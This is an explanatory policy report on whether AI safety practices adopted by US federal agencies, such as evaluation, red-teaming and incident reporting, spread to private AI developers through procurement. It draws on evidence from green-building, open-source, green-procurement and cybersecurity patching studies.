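# Do safety practices adopted by government agencies spread to private AI developers?

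## What does it mean for a government safety practice to spread to AI developers?

Many proposals for governing artificial intelligence in the United States start with federal agencies, which would test the AI systems they use, have people try to break them, and report what goes wrong. Private developers would then adopt the same practices, either because they sell to the government or because the government's standard becomes the norm. The conduct of frontier developers matters most here. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

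The expectation that government practices will spread rests on the government's size as a customer. In the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024), the Biden administration described the federal government as the largest single buyer in the US economy. It put federal spending at over $750 billion a year, and information technology purchases at more than $100 billion in 2023. AI was a small part of this. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) reports $3.3 billion in federal awards for AI in 2022.

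Schoemaker, a US Air Force major who wrote the paper as a fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also writes that companies develop business processes to satisfy federal terms and then "often pass these requirements onto the commercial side of their business", but cites no study for this claim. Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, writes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the federal purchasing system will "turn the customer's preference into the supplier's requirement", even where the government insists that a scheme is voluntary.

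Politicians and companies have held versions of the same view. Senator Gary Peters told a Senate hearing that private industry had not yet standardized how it evaluates AI for risk, and that federal procurement policy could shape those standards across the private sector (*Chairman Peters Opening Statement*, 2023). He later told Nextgov/FCW that procurement was "a very effective way for us to think about AI regulation" (*Improving government capacity is key for AI deployment, experts tell Congress*, 2024). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested that Congress make bidders for federal contracts self-attest to AI standards (*Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, 2023, quoted in Schoemaker). An attestation is a supplier's signed statement that it follows a practice, usually without outside checking.

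Government efforts to spread safety practices to private companies predate those aimed at AI developers. In *President Signs Executive Order Charting New Course to Improve the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), the White House urged private companies to follow the government's lead on security and said that federal purchasing power should "drive the market to build security into all software from the ground up". The announcement relied on two different mechanisms, leading by example and using purchasing power.

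By mid-2026, organizations were proposing to apply the idea to frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) asked President Trump to make federal contracts conditional on a completed evaluation before release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that agencies stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation, and stop buying products that rely on such systems for sensitive work. Both organizations also asked for legislation that would bind developers directly, instead of relying on government purchasing alone.

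### Agency practice, procurement requirement, law

Three kinds of government action can involve the same safety practice, and discussions of "government standards" often run them together.

An agency can follow a practice itself. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues memoranda that bind federal agencies but not companies. M-24-10, issued in March 2024, told agencies how to manage the risks of the AI they use, and M-24-18, issued in October 2024, covered the AI they buy. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced both with new memoranda, again one on use and one on purchasing.

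A procurement requirement is a condition that a supplier must meet to sell to the government. It binds through the contract, and a company that dislikes the condition can decline the business. President Trump distinguished procurement from regulation in the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order on the political neutrality of AI models. The order says the government should be hesitant to regulate models "in the private marketplace" but has a duty to be selective about which ones it buys.

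A law binds every company within its scope, whoever its customers are. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a markup of OpenAI's proposal, notes that California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, is already in force with its own definitions and penalties. Illinois lawmakers passed the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). A developer that hires an auditor because Illinois requires one is obeying a law, not adopting a practice that spread from an agency.

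Voluntary arrangements are harder to classify. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that was formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models under agreements that developers chose to sign. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, set up another voluntary scheme for access to models before release and disclaimed any licensing power. Tillipman argues that government purchasing can put pressure on developers to join such a scheme. An agency can make participation a *floor*, which a bidder must meet to be eligible, or a *discriminator*, which earns a bidder a better rating. Tillipman thinks the discriminator often has more influence at first, because bidders adjust to it before anyone announces a mandate.

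### From executive order to contract

A president's order binds a software company that sells to agencies only after the order has passed through several offices. The 2025 order on political neutrality has completed that process. Its subject is not safety in the usual sense, but a safety rule could take the same route.

1. On 23 July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models developed in line with two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order gave OMB 120 days to write guidance.
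2. OMB issued memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. It listed documents that agencies should request from vendors, such as acceptable use policies and information about the model, and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, as ExecutiveGov reported.
3. On 8 May 2026 the Energy Department turned the memorandum into instructions for its own buyers, in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). For a government-wide rule, officials would amend the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for federal purchasing, or authorize a formal deviation from it.
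4. The department's contracting officers put a standard clause into solicitations and contracts. Compliance is material to eligibility and payment, and a breach can end the contract.
5. The contractor must put the same clause into its subcontracts, at every tier. A term of this kind is a flow-down clause.

The clause came nine and a half months after the order, and it covers less than the order's title might suggest. The department applied it where AI is a predominant function of the purchase. It exempted national security systems and, for the time being, the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run its laboratories. Common commercial products with a little AI in them, such as Microsoft Office, may also fall outside the clause.

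But federal contract terms can also affect AI developers that haven't signed them. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* describes a draft clause from the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, that would make the main contractor responsible for an AI provider that never signed the contract. Tillipman notes that even without a clause explicitly extending the terms to suppliers, a contractor that certifies compliance risks liability under the False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for federal money, if its AI supplier's failures make the certification untrue. Contractors therefore have their own reasons to push model developers to accept federal terms.

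### Evaluation, red-teaming and incident reporting

The practices people most often propose spreading from government agencies to AI developers are evaluation, red-teaming and incident reporting. Each takes a different form at an agency than at a frontier developer.

*Evaluation* is structured testing of what an AI model can do and how it behaves. The Energy Department requires tests for accuracy, bias, security vulnerabilities and robustness before it puts an AI system into operation. A frontier developer might measure how much a new model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

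In *red-teaming*, people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. An agency could ask staff to try to trick its benefit claims chatbot into disclosing another claimant's records. A developer's red team might spend weeks trying to get an unreleased model to give weapons advice that it normally refuses to give.

*Incident reporting* means telling an authority, a customer or the public about a failure or harmful event. An agency whose network is broken into reports it to the government's cybersecurity agency. A frontier developer would report, for example, that outsiders had gained access to its model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Schoemaker points out that a cyber incident typically involves an attacker, whereas an AI incident can also arise when a model does what its owner intended. An agency with a good procedure for reporting break-ins may have no procedure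 for AI incidents of this kind.

A larger mismatch is in timing, because agencies mostly govern the use of AI and some risks can arise earlier. The Energy Department classes a system as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, health, safety or critical infrastructure. By that test, a modest model that screens loan applications is high-impact, while an extremely capable model that summarizes memos is not. The risks on OpenAI's list come largely from capability: help with cyber or biological attacks, loss of human control, and AI that accelerates the development of further AI. Several of them can arise while the developer is still training the model or using it only internally. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites unauthorized access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos as proof that a serious incident can happen before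 a release.

The agency procedure ordinarily starts with a proposed use, though some federal checks cover earlier stages. For riskier deployments, the Energy Department asks vendors what they did before and after training, and Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) records that CAISI's agreements allow tests before release. A frontier developer could apply the ordinary procedure to every chatbot in its own offices without changing its training runs. For the procedure to address frontier risks, someone has to rework it to check models rather than uses.

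### Three degrees of spread

Suppose a federal contract requires an AI supplier to report, within a fixed number of days, any harmful action its model takes without authorization.

If the supplier reports such cases only when they occur in the government's version of the product, that is *contract-only compliance*. It may help the agency a great deal, but it doesn't help other customers. If the supplier reports them for all its products and customers, that is *company-wide adoption*. If firms that do not sell to the government also start reporting them, that is *market-wide adoption*.

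A *spillover* is any change in private behaviour that a government rule causes outside the purchases it covers. A flow-down clause that binds forty subcontractors changes how forty more companies behave, but it causes no spillover if each complies only for its share of the federal work. Some cases fall between the named degrees, such as a supplier that extends its reporting to banks and hospitals but not to the general public.

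How a developer complies can determine how far a practice spreads, even if no one chooses this deliberately. If the developer retrains the model that all its customers share, everyone receives the change, whereas a filter or special instructions added to the federal version affect only that version.

The proponents make different claims. Schoemaker describes company-wide adoption, while Peters hoped for something closer to market-wide adoption. Tillipman's central claim is that companies wanting federal business will accept federal terms, which could be true even if they follow those terms only on federal contracts. Tillipman concedes that procurement rules do not directly apply to purely commercial deals, and expects wider effects to come through customers that do federal work. Evidence that suppliers obey their contracts therefore supports Tillipman's central claim but gives little support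 to Peters's.

Government purchasing terms that weaken AI safeguards could spread to developers in the same way as terms that strengthen them, so spread is not good in itself. *Tech Nonprofits to Feds*, a protest against proposed federal purchasing rules, accepts procurement as a legitimate policy tool but objects to its use against AI safeguards.

### What would count as evidence

To show that a federal rule changed private behaviour, a researcher needs to measure that behaviour before and after the rule. The timing of the first measurement is hard to choose because, in Tillipman's account, large contractors conform once the government signals its direction, which may be months before any clause exists. A baseline from the day the clause took effect would miss any changes they had already made.

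The researcher also needs a comparison group. Suppose that 30 percent of AI companies with federal contracts test their models for help with cyberattacks before a rule, and 60 percent do so afterwards. If the share among companies without federal contracts rises from 30 to 50 percent over the same period, the rule accounts for roughly 10 of the 30 points, provided testing would have increased equally in both groups without it. But if the companies without contracts were copying the federal standard, the rule also caused part of their 20-point increase, and subtracting the full 20 points understates its effect. The more completely a practice spreads through a market, the smaller the effect this comparison will show. A test for market-wide adoption needs a group that the rule could hardly have influenced, or a similar practice that the rule didn't cover.

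Researchers have very little basis for comparing frontier AI developers that supply the federal government with those that don't. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs, and Tillipman observes that the major ones already supply the government. Researchers can instead compare a developer's federal products with its commercial ones, or study developers abroad, though foreign companies face different laws and customers.

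Lawsuits and other laws can also change a company's practices, which makes it hard to tell whether a government practice was the cause. OpenAI names three state laws on frontier AI, the European Union's code of practice for AI and work with Britain's AI Security Institute, all of which put pressure on the same few companies. Attacks make the cause especially hard to identify, because one attack can prompt both the rule and the change in behaviour. The White House presented its 2021 cybersecurity order as a response to recent intrusions, including the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline incidents, so a company that tightened its security that summer might have been responding to the order or to news of the attacks.

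Developers can also influence government practice, so when an agency and a developer follow the same practice, the agency may have copied the developer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the emerging consensus on frontier AI rules as a coevolution of governments and companies, and Tillipman expects developers to help write the terms of the 2026 voluntary scheme.

It is also hard to measure whether a practice has spread. An attestation proves only that someone signed a statement. Published safety reports are better evidence, but Khan notes that under OpenAI's proposal the developer would write the safety framework, report on it and choose what to redact. There is no agreed method of evaluating some frontier risks, including loss of control, so two companies that both say they evaluate for them may be doing very different things.

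With so few companies, small details may be better evidence of spread than averages. Suppose a federal contract sets an unusual reporting deadline that appears in no state law or industry code, and a developer then offers the same deadline to commercial customers who never asked for it. The match would probably not be a coincidence. Internal documents that gave the contract as the reason would be even stronger evidence.

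## How can public buying change what private firms do, and has the effect been measured?

A practice spreads beyond a federal contract only if the supplier has a reason to follow it for other customers too, or if firms without a contract have a reason to copy it. Proposals for AI sometimes leave out this reason. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), for instance, asserts that procurement standards influence commercial suppliers who want government contracts, and offers the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification for contractors as a model. Economists have described the possible reasons in more detail and measured a few of them, mostly in markets for environmentally friendly goods.

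### From government sales to other customers

A software company that adds a security feature for a government agency may find it easier to ship the feature to everyone than to build, test and document a second version, because one product line is often cheaper than two. Companies face a similar choice when the European Union tightens a rule. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents this choice as a decision tree in which the company decides whether to stay in the European market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep another version for other countries. The parallel is close, except that a procurement requirement covers only what the government buys, rather than every sale in the market.

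Flow-down clauses pass contract requirements on to subcontractors, so a subcontractor that supplies an AI model faces the same choice as the main contractor. It can change its whole business or only the federal part, depending on its own costs.

Government demand can also increase the number of people who know how to meet a requirement. If agencies insist on outside tests of AI systems, testing firms will train assessors, whom a bank can later hire to test its own systems. But when skilled people are scarce, government demand may draw them away from private customers and raise their fees. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, cite a 1997 analysis by the economist Donald Marron that raised this possibility for green goods, but they found no clear example of it.

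A shared standard may fail to spread even when everyone would gain from it, because no one wants to move first. For example, builders wait for local architects to learn a building standard while the architects wait for builders to ask for it. Economists call this excess inertia. A government that commits to one standard gives architects a guaranteed customer and shows everyone which of several competing standards to learn. Simcoe and Toffel give the example of organic food, where competing private labels had confused farmers and shoppers before the US Department of Agriculture set up its own certification.

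Private buyers who can't judge a product themselves may rely on a government credential. A hospital with no security specialists, for example, could take an AI system's federal authorization as evidence that the system is reasonably secure. Simcoe and Toffel expect this effect to be strongest when few buyers already know the credential. They also mention that private buyers might instead decide the government is already doing enough and lose interest.

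Published government information can reach companies even when the government buys nothing from them. If an agency releases its test questions or a guide to red-teaming, any developer can use them for free, including one that would never accept a federal contract. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) cites research on how government-backed mapping of the human genome and of the Earth affected private work in biotechnology and mineral extraction. Free material lowers the cost of adopting a practice but doesn't oblige anyone to adopt it.

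These routes differ in how far they spread a practice. The savings from keeping a single product line can lead a government supplier to adopt a practice across the whole company, but they give firms with no government customers no reason to change. Those firms can still hire trained staff, follow a common standard and use free information, so these routes are more likely to lead to market-wide adoption.

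### An illustrative cost model

A simple model made for this report, with invented numbers, illustrates when a supplier would extend a practice to all its customers.

Let *G* be the firm's profit from government sales before it pays for the required practice. Let *p* be the cost of the practice on the government version, *q* the net extra cost of extending it to all customers, and *D* the cost of keeping a separate government version. The firm has three options, and its gain from each, compared with having no government business, is:

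- extend the practice to everyone: *G − p − q*
- split its products: *G − p − D*
- leave the government market: 0

The firm leaves if *p* plus the smaller of *q* and *D* exceeds *G*. Otherwise, it extends the practice when *q* is below *D* and splits its products when *q* is above *D*.

| *G* | *p* | *D* | *q* | Gain if it extends | Gain if it splits | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 70 | 50 | Extend |
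| 100 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 50 | Split |
| 40 | 20 | 30 | 60 | −40 | −10 | Leave |

*G* affects whether the firm stays in the government market, but not its choice between extending and splitting. With *q* at 60 and *D* at 30, the firm would still split its products if *G* rose from 100 to 1,000. The government's size as a customer is therefore a much better reason to expect contract-only compliance than company-wide adoption.

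Size can still matter in two ways. If the government buys most of what a firm makes, the firm has few other customers to cover, so *q* is likely to be small. A large *G* also lets an agency demand more. If the contract ruled out separate versions, a firm with *G* at 100 and *q* at 60 would extend the practice to all its customers and still gain 20. With *G* at 40 and the same *q*, it would give up the contract. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* similarly distinguishes the absolute size of the European market, which encourages companies to stay in it, from its relative size, which encourages them to sell the compliant product elsewhere.

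The net cost *q* can be negative, because other customers may pay more for a product that follows the practice. Setup costs may explain why the firm hadn't adopted the practice already. Suppose a testing team costs 20, and commercial customers would pay an extra 10 for tested products. Without a government contract, the firm would lose 10 by hiring the team, so it doesn't. Once the firm needs the team for a contract, it can test its commercial products too and earn the extra 10.

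One-off costs of this kind may be common in AI. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* reports a European Commission estimate that the draft AI Act would add 6 to 10 percent to investment in developing high-risk systems. It notes that companies would pay a significant share of this only once. A separate study for the Commission put the figure as high as 17 percent.

The paper also predicts that companies are more likely to extend European requirements worldwide when they cover risk management systems, record-keeping and cybersecurity. A notice telling users that they are talking to an AI system would be cheap to extend (low *q*), but also cheap to confine to Europe (low *D*), so the outcome is harder to predict. For general-purpose models, the paper predicts more spread if developers can't comply without fundamentally changing the model. That would make *D* high, although several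 AI developers already sell separate government versions of their products.

The model leaves out firms that don't sell to the government. *G* is zero for them, and a federal rule can change their behaviour only by making the practice cheaper or making their customers want it.

### Green buildings in California

Simcoe and Toffel's study of green building provides unusually direct evidence on how public buying affects private firms. They say no one had previously tested whether government purchasing could lead a private market to adopt a particular standard, even though governments often gave this as a reason for buying green.

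The standard was LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), a voluntary certification programme that the nonprofit US Green Building Council started in 1998. Builders earn points for features ranging from bike racks to the clean-up of contaminated land, and the total determines the level of certification. A developer who plans to certify a building first registers it with the council. Simcoe and Toffel counted registrations rather than certifications, because certification typically came two to three years later and few registered buildings seemed to fail certification.

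By 2008, 40 California cities had adopted a green building policy. Seven of them also imposed requirements on private buildings, so Simcoe and Toffel left those seven out of the main comparison. The remaining policies applied only to the cities' own buildings. Irvine, for example, required LEED certification for new public buildings of more than 5,000 square feet but placed no obligation on private developers.

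Cities with these policies were larger, richer, better educated and more environmentally minded than other cities, and any of those differences could have led to more green private buildings. Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared them with cities that had similar populations and similar environmental preferences, as measured by the Toyota Prius's share of registered cars. They found no adequate match for seven cities, including the four largest in the state, which left 26 cities with a policy and 180 comparison cities. The two groups were also similar, on average, in income, education and votes on environmental ballot measures, though none of these had been used for matching.

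They then estimated how many more private buildings developers had registered by 2008 for each year a policy had been in place. They made the same estimate for LEED Accredited Professionals, the architects, contractors and others who had passed an exam on the standard. They also compared 80 cities that had no policy but bordered a city with one to 291 matched cities.

| Estimated effect per year of policy | Cities with a policy | Neighbouring cities without one |
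|---|---|---|
| Extra private LEED registrations | 2.1 (30%) | 0.15 (12%) |
| Extra accredited professionals | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (10%) |

The percentages are easy to misread because each is the effect of one year of policy divided by the average total for 2001 to 2008. Private registrations in the main comparison averaged 7.4 over those eight years, or slightly less than one a year, so an extra 2.1 a year is a large effect. NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* (2013), a summary of an earlier draft, described LEED as spreading nearly twice as fast among private developers in cities with a policy.

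The policies also led the cities to register 0.56 more of their own buildings a year. If the estimates are right, private developers registered almost four extra buildings for every extra public one.

The results for neighbouring cities help rule out some other explanations. A city with a green policy might also have approved green private projects faster, or preferred to rent offices in green buildings, but neither would directly benefit a developer building in the next city.

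The evidence is weaker when Simcoe and Toffel compare each city with itself before and after its policy. Private registrations and accreditations both grew faster afterwards in the cities with a policy and in neighbouring cities, but the increases were statistically significant only in the neighbouring cities. But professionals in those neighbouring cities were already gaining accreditation faster than those in the comparison cities before the policies took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public debate before a policy passed may have prompted people to take the accreditation exam early. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if green building was already growing quickly in those regions for other reasons.

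#### Why did private developers follow?

Simcoe and Toffel tested several explanations for the effect. If the policies had worked by raising awareness of LEED, the effect should have been larger where residents already wanted green products. The effect was generally no larger in cities with more Priuses, more graduates or more votes for environmental measures. The estimates for education and voting were close to zero. Those for Prius ownership were imprecise, and one alternative calculation did find a larger effect in cities with more Priuses. If the policies had worked by lowering existing suppliers' prices, the effect should have been larger in small cities, where competition was weaker, but it was not.

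Simcoe and Toffel favour the coordination explanation, which requires that more accredited professionals lead to more green buildings and vice versa. A simple correlation can't separate these two effects, so they used instrumental variables, which affect the outcome only by changing the suspected cause.

The study estimated the effect of accredited professionals on buildings by using the number of cities with green policies between 25 and 50 miles away. Architects and contractors often work across a region, so a policy in a distant city could increase the number of accredited professionals available locally. The estimate covers 244 cities that had more than 20,000 residents and no policy of their own. Increasing the number of professionals within 25 miles by a factor of about 2.7 led to 0.56 more private registrations in a city by 2008.

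To estimate the opposite effect, that of private LEED registrations on the number of accredited professionals, they used the amount of new construction in each city, adjusted for population. More construction means more chances that someone will register a LEED building, whatever local architects think of the standard. Each additional private registration led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city.

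Both effects are positive, as the coordination explanation requires, but Simcoe and Toffel acknowledge that this doesn't prove a deadlock existed. The first estimate also depends on the assumption that policies 25 to 50 miles away influenced local developers only through the supply of professionals. But developers can also work across a region, and one who learned about LEED in a distant city might have used it at home. In that case, some of the effect attributed to the professionals would come from the developer's own learning.

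Simcoe and Toffel did not measure whether the additional buildings were better for the environment. They cite engineering studies that link LEED to lower energy use, as well as reports of certified buildings that saved no energy. Similarly, a count of AI developers that obtain a safety certificate would not show whether their systems were safer.

### What made LEED a favourable case?

The cities could use an existing standard, LEED, which 90 percent of the purchasing rules in Simcoe and Toffel's data specified. LEED was also new enough that many suppliers had not yet committed to it, so a guaranteed public customer could influence their decision. AI evaluation is also at an early stage, but for some frontier risks there is no agreed method that a contract could specify.

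The same local suppliers worked for cities and private property developers. An architect who passed the LEED exam to win a contract for a public library could use the same knowledge on an office block. The exam cost about $350 in 2004 and required perhaps 20 hours of study beyond a preparation course. In AI, outside testing firms could similarly apply what they learn from government work to private projects. But if a frontier developer meets a federal requirement with its own employees, the expertise stays inside that company, and competitors can't hire those employees for a single project as they could an outside firm.

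Certification was also easy to see, because owners could hang a plaque in the lobby and the council listed certified buildings in a public database. Several studies had found that certified buildings earned 3 to 5 percent more rent, while the extra design and paperwork cost roughly $30,000 for a typical project. In the cost model, a rent premium lowers *q* and can make it negative. Private customers may also pay more for some AI safety practices, such as protection of their data. They have less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

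Government was also a major customer, accounting for 26 percent of US spending on maintenance and repair construction. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results to markets where the government buys only a small share, the practice brings few direct benefits, or the standards are already mature. The first two conditions hold for much of frontier AI.

Even where conditions are favourable, a purchasing rule can lock in the wrong standard. Simcoe and Toffel see a particular risk when companies wrote the standard to head off stricter regulation. They also note that a pass-or-fail threshold can lead suppliers to aim just above it, including some that would otherwise have done more.

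### Other studies of procurement spillovers

To save money, the French prime minister directed government agencies in September 2012 to favour open-source software, whose code anyone can read, use and modify. Nagle (2019), in *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, compared France with 20 other countries before and after the directive, using more than 62 million code contributions made on the software platform GitHub between 2009 and 2016. As a further check, Nagle compared France with a synthetic France, a weighted mix of other countries.

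The directive led to nearly 600,000 additional open-source contributions a year from France. It also raised the number of French companies using open-source software by between 0.6 and 5.4 percent a year, a wide range. Those companies did not have to follow the agencies, so this is close to market-wide adoption. Italy passed a very similar law at almost the same time but never enforced it, and Nagle found no comparable gains there. This suggests that agencies have to change what they buy before private firms respond.

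But open-source software is usually free, so companies could adopt it to save money. A safety practice that adds costs or delays a product would be harder to spread this way. Evidence on alternative fuels has a similar limitation. Simcoe and Toffel describe a 2010 study by Kenneth Corts, which found that when governments bought vehicles able to run on both petrol and ethanol, more local filling stations began to sell ethanol. Those stations were responding to new customers.

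#### Changes inside contractors

Chiappinelli, Dalò and Giuffrida (2024), in *The greener, the better?*, looked for changes in firms that win contracts under a US federal programme that tells agencies to buy products with as much recycled content as practicable. The programme covers about a sixth of federal procurement spending. The researchers followed publicly traded companies from 2007 to 2019 and compared those that had won their first green contract with those that hadn't yet won one or never did.

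Winning a contract reduced a company's emissions per dollar of assets by about 5 percent. The reduction became statistically significant in the second year after the award and lasted beyond the contract. Labour productivity rose by 10 percent, spending on research and development increased, and sales to private customers did not fall. Chiappinelli and colleagues found no sign that the winners had been cleaner than other companies beforehand.

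The improvement looks like company-wide adoption because the emissions figures cover the whole firm, but it has other possible explanations. The researchers detected no effect on total emissions. If a contract helps a company grow, its emissions per dollar of assets can fall while its total emissions stay the same. The winning firms also replaced some of their ordinary federal sales with green ones, so part of the improvement may have come from federal work alone. *The Greener, the Better?* (Chiappinelli, Dalò and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper, keeps the main results, but its abstract no longer includes the claim that the effects persist in the long run.

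German studies have found more mixed results. *Does Green Public Procurement Trigger Environmental Innovations?* (Krieger and Zipperer, 2022) found that winning a green public contract raised a firm's probability of introducing a more environmentally friendly product by 20 percentage points. Small and medium-sized firms accounted for this result, and the effect on larger firms was not statistically significant. The contracts also had no significant effect on whether firms adopted greener processes. An earlier paper, *Green Public Procurement and the Innovation Activities of Firms* (Zipperer, 2019), found some support for an effect on new products in general but no conclusive evidence for environmental ones.

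The null result on processes matters for AI because evaluation, red-teaming and incident reporting are processes rather than product features. A buyer can inspect a product more easily than the way its supplier works. The weak result for larger firms is also discouraging, because most frontier developers are big companies or are backed by them. Chiappinelli and colleagues likewise found stronger effects in smaller firms and in those that depended more on green federal contracts.

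The wording of a requirement may matter too. *The effects of public procurement requirements and voluntary standards* argues that tenders that treat a voluntary standard as a rigid threshold should have the opposite effect on innovation from those that use it as a flexible benchmark. In its survey data from 5,127 German firms, procurement requirements and voluntary standards were each associated with a higher probability of environmental product innovation, but this kind of analysis can't easily show which caused which.

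*Public procurement as an innovation policy* (Chiappinelli, Giuffrida and Spagnolo, 2025) reviews the wider research and concludes that public purchasing can promote innovation effectively, but that a solid assessment needs more work. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Can public procurement drive innovation?* lists poorly trained procurement staff and aversion to risk among the obstacles. Both would make it harder for an agency to judge an AI developer's safety evidence.

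#### A spillover among AI companies

Beraja and colleagues studied AI companies directly, though they measured new products, not safety. They looked at Chinese facial-recognition firms with police contracts. Some of the police agencies were in areas with many high-resolution surveillance cameras, and their contractors gained access to far more video. The study compared these contractors with firms whose police contracts came with less data. Because every firm had a police contract, the advantages of having a government customer were less likely to explain the difference in new products.

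A data-rich contract led to about two additional commercial software products per firm within three years. Beraja and colleagues attribute much of the effect to firms using the same data, or an algorithm trained on it, for both government and commercial products. Government work also takes staff time away from commercial products, but in this case the benefit of shared data was larger. Beraja and colleagues contrast their result with a 2020 study by Clemens and Rogers, in which firms tended to specialize in what the government had ordered.

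The same distinction applies to safety work. Once a developer has written an automated test for a federal contract, running it on a commercial model may cost little. A red-team exercise that takes specialists several weeks costs nearly as much to repeat, and those specialists may already be busy testing the government's version.

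## Did federal cybersecurity orders change private patching and software development?

Since 2021, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has published a free list of software flaws that attackers are using. The government has also asked software makers to sign a statement about how they write code, and has tried to have outside assessors inspect defence contractors' networks. People who want procurement rules for AI often cite cybersecurity as a precedent, but these measures worked in different ways.

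| Measure | Who had to act | What they had to do | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog | Civilian federal agencies | Fix listed flaws by a deadline | CISA, mostly through automated reports |
| Secure software attestation | Companies whose software agencies used | Sign a statement about how they develop software | Usually no one |
| Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) | Defence contractors | Protect sensitive information on their networks | The contractor or an outside assessor |

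### A public list of flaws that attackers use

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break in. Organizations usually fix one by installing a patch, an update from the software's maker, but they can't install every patch at once. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, a blog post by CISA staff Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, reports over 25,000 new vulnerabilities in 2022. Attackers have used fewer than 4 percent of all known vulnerabilities, according to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the binding operational directive that created the KEV catalog in November 2021.

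CISA adds a vulnerability to the catalog only if it has a standard identification number, reliable evidence shows that attackers have exploited it, and a clear remedy exists. The 2021 directive required civilian agencies to fix each listed vulnerability within two weeks by default, or within six months if its identification number dated from before 2021. An agency that couldn't apply the fix had to take the affected machine off its network, and CISA granted no waivers. But agencies that missed a deadline faced no penalty, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes.

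Private companies had no such duty, except where they ran systems on an agency's behalf. CISA recommended the catalog to everyone and let security companies do much of the distribution. By the time the catalog passed 1,000 entries, Palo Alto Networks, Tenable, Qualys, Rapid7 and others had built it into products that organizations use to decide what to patch. Hospital staff using one of these products can see a warning beside a listed flaw even if they have never heard of the directive.

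#### Did organizations patch listed flaws faster?

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) measures how quickly organizations fix listed vulnerabilities. It uses scans of more than a million organizations worldwide by Bitsight, a company that monitors organizations' security from the outside. The scans generally reach only internet-facing machines, and the study covered about a fifth of the catalog. Even so, 35 percent of the organizations had at least one listed vulnerability at some point in 2023.

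Organizations fixed half of the listed vulnerabilities within 175 days of Bitsight detecting them, compared with 621 days for unlisted ones. The federal deadlines ranged from one week to six months, and organizations met them for only 40 percent of the listed vulnerabilities that Bitsight detected.

The catalog may not have caused the 446-day difference. CISA lists vulnerabilities that attackers are already using, and organizations have good reason to fix those quickly even without a list. Attacks make the news, and software makers and security firms send out their own warnings. Listed vulnerabilities are also more severe. In Edwards's sample, nearly 60 percent of them were rated critical, the highest severity, compared with 30 percent of unlisted ones. And because CISA lists only vulnerabilities with a known remedy, the catalog leaves out some of those that would stay open longest.

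Comparing vulnerabilities of equal severity removes part of the problem. Organizations fixed listed critical vulnerabilities 2.6 times faster than unlisted ones, and listed high-severity vulnerabilities (the next level down) 1.8 times faster. For medium-severity vulnerabilities, there was almost no difference.

That last result weakens the case that the catalog itself speeds up patching. Security teams would probably prioritize critical vulnerabilities anyway, so the catalog should be most useful for medium-severity ones that attackers are exploiting, which teams would otherwise leave for later. Perhaps many teams sort by severity first and consult the catalog only afterwards. Or perhaps the catalog has little influence of its own, and organizations respond to publicity about severe attacks.

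Evidence on ransomware also suggests that organizations respond to the attacks themselves. On average, organizations fixed listed vulnerabilities about 2.5 times faster when the vulnerabilities were known to be used by ransomware gangs, which lock up an organization's data and demand payment. CISA only began identifying these vulnerabilities in its catalog in October 2023, so before then organizations must have learned about the ransomware from another source.

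A better study would compare listed vulnerabilities with the many that attackers also exploit but CISA hasn't listed. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9*, an analysis with Cisco of data from 9.6 million machines, found that the catalog omitted about 94 percent of vulnerabilities with reliable evidence of exploitation. A researcher could pair listed and unlisted vulnerabilities of similar severity and age, or track how quickly organizations patched the same vulnerability before and after CISA listed it. The pairs would still not match perfectly, since CISA probably favours vulnerabilities in products that agencies use.

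No one appears to have published a study of this kind. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a paper on why organizations do or don't install patches, assumed that CISA's mandates had affected these organizations but noted that there was little data for investigating the effect.

#### Agencies compared with other organizations

There is better evidence that the directive changed agencies' own behaviour. Edwards found that federal agencies were 63 percent more likely than other organizations to fix a listed vulnerability by its deadline, an average gap of about 15 percentage points. For critical vulnerabilities with a one-week deadline, agencies met it 53.6 percent of the time and other organizations 34.2 percent.

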